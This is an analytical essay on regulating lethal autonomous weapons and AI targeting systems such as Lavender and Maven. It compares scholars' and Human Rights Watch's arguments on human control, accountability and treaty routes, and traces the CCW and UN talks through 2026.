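Loitering munitions, which circle over an area before they dive into a target, add uncertainty about where the attack will happen. Bode reports that the antipersonnel models she examined can fly for 15 minutes to six hours and have a range of 5 to 50 km. With a 50 km range, the victim could be anywhere in an area of nearly 8,000 square kilometres. It can also be hard to find out afterwards how much control anyone had. If investigators can't tell whether a drone was in autonomous or manual mode, they can't tell who chose its target. The maker of the Kargu-2, the drone suspected of autonomous attacks in Libya, had advertised "both autonomous and manual modes", but after UN experts reported the attacks, it maintained that an operator fully performs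 the drone's missions.

### AI that advises on targets

Human control can be weak even when a person approves every attack. Human Rights Watch cites reporting by *+972 Magazine* on Lavender, an Israeli system that flagged tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected members of armed groups. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name, in many cases checking only that the target was male, although they knew the system made mistakes. Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, because it does not carry out attacks, so a rule that covered only autonomous weapons would not apply to it.

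The practice is spreading. In the campaign against Iran that began in February 2026, US forces reportedly used the Maven system with Anthropic's language model Claude to identify priority targets, even though the Pentagon broke with the company that month. Some critics blamed over-reliance on AI for targeting errors and civilian deaths.

Human Rights Watch wants an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions. Before lifting it, states would have to keep the speed and scale of these systems within the "cognitive capacities" of their users. Human Rights Watch also argues that an army that chooses a faster system cannot then use lack of time to excuse skipping precautions. This argument is strong because the law requires only "feasible" precautions, and without such a limit an army could make almost any check unfeasible by buying faster software.

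Assaad and Dorsey would allow such systems under conditions. They would require designers to identify the legal obligations at the planning stage and build software whose reasoning people can examine. Operators would need legal as well as technical training, and the authority to question or override a recommendation. Armed forces would have to reject any system that cannot support lawful use. Assaad and Dorsey think Lavender could in principle have passed a formal Article 36 review, because the problem was more how the army used it than how it was designed. This reflects Kawai's distinction between means and methods, and suggests that limits on use, such as a minimum time for each target, would do more than another review of the software. They don't propose a specific minimum, and neither does Human Rights Watch.

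### Is human judgement more reliable?

There is a case against requiring a human decision. In a footnote, Kawai quotes a 2006 article in which Schmitt saw no scientific basis for concluding that human perception and judgement are necessarily "more acute or reliable than that of machines". Kawai attaches the remark to a sentence about drones and does not answer it, but it matters more for autonomous weapons. Kane and Mayhew concede part of this case, writing that robots do not get tired and are free of emotion and stress. If software made half as many mistakes as soldiers do, requiring a soldier to decide would lead to more civilian deaths.

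Human Rights Watch thinks machines are unlikely ever to interpret people's behaviour as accurately as humans do. It cites a test in which an AI model would have used force against someone moving backwards in a wheelchair, because it predicted that wheelchairs would move forward. More data only increased the model's confidence. Every copy of such software would share the error, whereas soldiers tend to make different mistakes. But one model's failure is weak evidence about later models, and AI has improved too fast for anyone to be confident about what it will never do.

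Its other reply is that even a weapon that made no mistakes would violate human dignity, because a machine cannot understand the value of the life it takes. The paper quotes Christof Heyns, the UN expert who raised the issue at the Human Rights Council in 2013, as arguing that a human being somewhere must decide to use lethal force and take responsibility for each death.

But someone decides to launch an autonomous weapon, and artillery crews often never see the people they kill. The two weapons differ partly in degree, in how much the person deciding knows about who will die. Tight limits on area, time and targets would therefore answer some of the dignity objection, though not for those who think a machine should never select a human being as a target. People at risk from the weapon might also care more about its accuracy than about whether a person or a machine chose the target.

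Schmitt's remark does not solve the problem of accountability, because even a very accurate weapon would sometimes kill the wrong people. Better software also does not have to replace the operator, who could still make every decision to fire while the software warns that a lorry is probably civilian or blocks the shot.

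## Do the authors want a treaty, and where should it be negotiated?

Of the four authors, only Altmann clearly wants a ban on autonomous weapons. Kane and Mayhew seem to sympathise with the states that want one but never call for one themselves. Kawai suspects that existing law is not enough and leaves open what states should add to it.

### Altmann's ban and how to check it

In 2020 Altmann thought a ban or limits "unrealistic" in the CCW because militarily important states opposed them. He expected that supporters would probably have to seek a ban elsewhere, as they had for landmines and cluster munitions. After CCW talks failed to ban those weapons, one government (Canada for landmines, Norway for cluster munitions) invited willing states to negotiate separately. These states could vote if they failed to agree, so none had a veto. The resulting treaties of 1997 and 2008 ban the weapons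 outright, but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither.

Altmann says in a footnote that a ban on autonomous weapons would be effective only if the most important countries took part. He saw a "slight chance" of such a ban because armies had not yet introduced the weapons, but he thought even that would require the great powers to rethink their strategies in part. His negotiating route avoids a veto by those countries, but he doesn't explain what would make them join later.

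Checking compliance is also difficult. A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may be the same aircraft with different software, so an army could pass an inspection and then change the software. Altmann warns that limits on software-based technologies would need inspections at any time and place and extensive monitoring of data traffic. Armed forces, companies and the public would hardly accept that. He therefore suggests that investigators may have to work after the fact, and refers readers to his 2013 paper with Mark Gubrud on compliance measures.

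If a government accused its neighbour of letting a drone choose its own target, the neighbour would have to show who selected the target, when, and what that person could see. Its records of the attack could prove this if the army had kept them and nobody had altered them. A distributed ledger, a shared database that makes tampering evident, might help. Kane and Mayhew mention the technology for arms control in general. An army could enter a coded fingerprint of each record at the time of the attack and reveal the record itself only if someone challenged it.

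Such a scheme would work better for Kawai's problem than for Altmann's. It could help a court find out who killed a lorry full of farm workers. But a flash war would start long before any investigator arrived, so the scheme could prevent one only by deterring armies from deploying the weapons.

A ban would also leave most military AI unrestricted. Altmann thought it could keep AI out of autonomous weapons, but that limits would be very hard to set on the many other uses inside the armed forces' own computer systems.

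### Kane and Mayhew on separate forums

Kane and Mayhew cite 2019 campaign figures in which 29 countries had explicitly called for a prohibition and 12 opposed a prohibition or a treaty. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, had also called for a prohibition. Kane and Mayhew thought the gap between the two sides had widened. European institutions also differed in emphasis. The European Parliament urged the EU in 2018 to work towards a treaty banning the weapons, but the European Commission's later guidelines on AI did not mention them.

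The best clue to Kane and Mayhew's own view is their comment on the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. They called the nuclear powers' dismissal of it "unfortunate and short-sighted" and predicted that it would not disappear if ignored. By the summer of 2020, 36 of the required 50 states had ratified the treaty, and it took effect in January 2021. No nuclear-armed state has joined. Kane and Mayhew evidently see some value in a treaty that the great powers reject, though they don't apply the point to autonomous weapons.

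Kane and Mayhew are more definite about how states should negotiate. Diplomats discuss nuclear weapons, conventional weapons, autonomous weapons and outer space in separate forums. Kane and Mayhew call these forums "silos" and want to overcome the divisions between them. Later events support this view. When Ukraine sent AI-guided drones against Russian early-warning radars, a conventional weapon created a nuclear danger that neither the nuclear nor the conventional forum covers well on its own. Wider talks would also let states trade concessions. Kane and Mayhew argue that China, with far fewer nuclear warheads than the United States or Russia, would not accept limits unless the talks covered other weapons and capabilities. However, adding subjects also gives governments more reasons to refuse.

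They also want negotiations to include private actors, since companies develop and sell many of the new technologies. They do not say whether companies should advise the negotiators or take on obligations. Companies' advice would be useful on technical questions, such as what a drone can record. But a company that sells autonomous drones has an interest in weak rules, and other companies' voluntary refusals do not bind it.

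### Kawai's treaties and voluntary regimes

Kawai traces weapons treaties back to 1868, when states renounced small explosive projectiles. They banned expanding "dumdum" bullets and the use of poison gas in 1899, biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. He says states have usually reacted to weapons instead of anticipating them, with military interests and strategic stability in mind.

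Kawai lists several voluntary regimes alongside the treaties. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group control exports that could help a country build a nuclear bomb. The Australia Group does the same for chemical and biological weapons, and the Missile Technology Control Regime for missiles. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. He regards treaties and voluntary regimes as complementary but fears that technology may outpace both.

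Export controls work best on scarce goods made by a few suppliers, and would work poorly on cheap drone parts. Altmann adds that they can slow a weapon's spread to other countries but cannot resolve instability among the countries that produce it.

In his last section, Kawai asks why states should regulate a new weapon and offers three kinds of reason. One is that the weapon lacks military necessity. He contrasts a 1995 US statement that a weapon is not prohibited if a military mission requires it with the legal scholar Simon O'Connor's view that the weapon's effects also matter. Kawai points out that the US position would allow virtually any weapon. If lawyers looked at effects, they could ask which effects contribute to a military benefit and whether an alternative would do.

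This test is useful for autonomous weapons. Much of the known military benefit in Ukraine came from drones that guided themselves only after a person had chosen the target, so armies may not need software that chooses whom to attack. That argument would weaken if heavier jamming stopped operators from seeing targets at all.

Kawai's other reasons are human dignity and the risk of unpredictable damage. Early rules might reduce that risk, but they could burden civilian uses before any harm has appeared, and he does not decide how much of a burden would be acceptable.

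He does defend the involvement of non-governmental organisations. He quotes the scholar David Davenport's objection that they are "accountable to no one", and replies that governments lack the capacity and expertise to deal with every public issue and should not monopolise public values. This reply explains why campaigners and scientists are useful, but not to whom they are accountable. The objection is not very damaging, though, because they have no vote in treaty talks.

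Kawai ends by suggesting that the problem may require "further considerations beyond the existing rules". He leans towards new regulation but does not choose between a treaty and something less binding.

### The talks since 2020

For several years the Geneva talks produced little more than principles. In 2023 the CCW's members told a group of government experts to formulate "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", so the experts could draft rules without deciding whether they would be binding. From 2024 the Dutch chair revised a "rolling text" at successive sessions. In September 2025, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), Brazil announced on behalf of 42 states that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. A year later, more than 70 states supported doing so.

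On 5 September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons systems (Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). Kane and Mayhew's complaint that states lacked a shared definition is therefore partly out of date.

The UN General Assembly became a second forum in December 2023, when it adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4. States held consultations in New York in May 2025, and Stop Killer Robots has since reported wider support in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The Assembly decides by majority, so no single state can block a resolution, but its resolutions are not binding. A state can also support a resolution without wanting a treaty, as the United States did in 2023 when it voted in favour while opposing binding rules.

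A better count comes from the CCW's review conference in November 2026. Halfway through, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, put the number at around 100 and named the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents. Support has probably grown since 2019, but by less than the rise from 29 states suggests. Those 29 had called for a prohibition, whereas binding rules could merely restrict some uses, and the Non-Aligned Movement already wanted a ban.

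### How consensus weakened the result

UN Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a binding agreement by the end of 2026, when he leaves office. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that in a video message to the review conference, he urged states to move towards negotiating one with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations.

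The CCW has 128 member states, and any one of them can block a decision. If all 98 supporters belong to the convention, they make up about three quarters of its members, but they still could not adopt anything on their own. A state that is content without an agreement can wait, while those that want one have to keep offering concessions.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened over the week. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, its main provisions were all in square brackets, which mark wording that states have not accepted. On Friday, the "protocol" became a "framework protocol", and later an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still contained the word "negotiate" and references to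 prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both. An hour and a half later, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the references to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and he relies partly on what delegates said about closed meetings. But Farge's Reuters report matches his account on the main points. Diplomats told her they had argued for hours over a few words, and she too attributes the weaker outcome to Russia's opposition.

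States now have until 2028 to draw up rules, which could be binding or optional, as NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) explains. Russia and the United States will have another chance to block the rules when the CCW decides whether to adopt them.

Altmann's forecast about the CCW has held up well, as the opposition of militarily important states is still the main obstacle six years later. Kawai's fear that technology would outpace regulation looks right too. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said after the talks that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy." Kane and Mayhew were right about the deadlock, although the agreed definition and the long draft show that the two sides could still do technical work together. Altmann also expected states to go elsewhere to get a ban, but this remains untested because they have not yet opened separate treaty negotiations.

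### Staying in the CCW or leaving it

The main reason to stay in the CCW is that it includes the countries whose weapons matter most. Its members have already spent years on a draft, and a consensus text would be hard for Russia or the United States to dismiss as the work of their critics. The conference's Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called the November deal proof that diplomacy "can still deliver concrete results". The convention's 1995 protocol also banned blinding lasers before they were in wide use, a good example of Altmann's preventive arms control. But armies had much less to lose from giving up blinding lasers than they would from giving up drones that work without a radio link.

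Another weakness in the case for staying is that members of the CCW choose which of its protocols to accept, so Russia could let a protocol on autonomous weapons pass and then decline to join it. Under the consensus rule, a government can therefore weaken obligations it never intends to accept.

Outside the CCW, supporters could write a clear ban without Russia's agreement. Løvold thinks they now have no other choice, and Farge reports that some former military officials also want states to be ready to consider this route. The parties to such a treaty could bar their armies from using the weapons and their companies from making or exporting them. They could also stigmatize the weapons, which might restrain governments that had not joined.

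That restraint has limits in a serious war. In 2023 the United States, which is outside the cluster munitions treaty, sent cluster munitions to Ukraine. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland began to leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia, which had never joined it. A country on Russia's border might support binding rules negotiated in Geneva if they also applied to Russia, but refuse a separate treaty that Russia didn't join. Some of the 98 supporters might therefore stay out of a separate treaty.

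The value of a treaty without the major powers depends largely on which danger it is meant to reduce. It would do little to prevent a flash war, because the most likely owners of the rival fleets that Altmann fears would not be members. But each new member would help address Kawai's concern with civilians and responsibility, because its forces would have to keep a person in charge of their attacks.

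### Measures short of a treaty

States have options besides a treaty. Kane and Mayhew want responses tailored to each technology and write that "one approach is not enough", while Kawai expects binding and voluntary rules to support each other. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which dozens of states have endorsed. It has no legal force, but governments that reject a treaty can still accept it. Rivals could also agree to keep their autonomous aircraft at a distance from each other, which would address the danger of a flash war more directly than a ban they refuse to sign.

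Voluntary measures do harm if governments use them as an excuse to avoid binding ones. Campaigners have some reason to suspect this after the November talks. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, complaining that states thought it "sufficient to just talk about the issue". But a political declaration need not delay a treaty, since different states could pursue each at the same time.

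Supporters of a ban also do not have to leave the CCW to prepare for its failure. They could keep negotiating in Geneva until 2028 while turning the rolling text into their own treaty and restoring the prohibitions that Russia removed. Small foreign ministries would have to staff two sets of talks, and Russia might cite the second as a reason to stop cooperating in the first. But the threat of a separate treaty would give the majority leverage it lacked in November, when Russia could refuse to compromise with few consequences.
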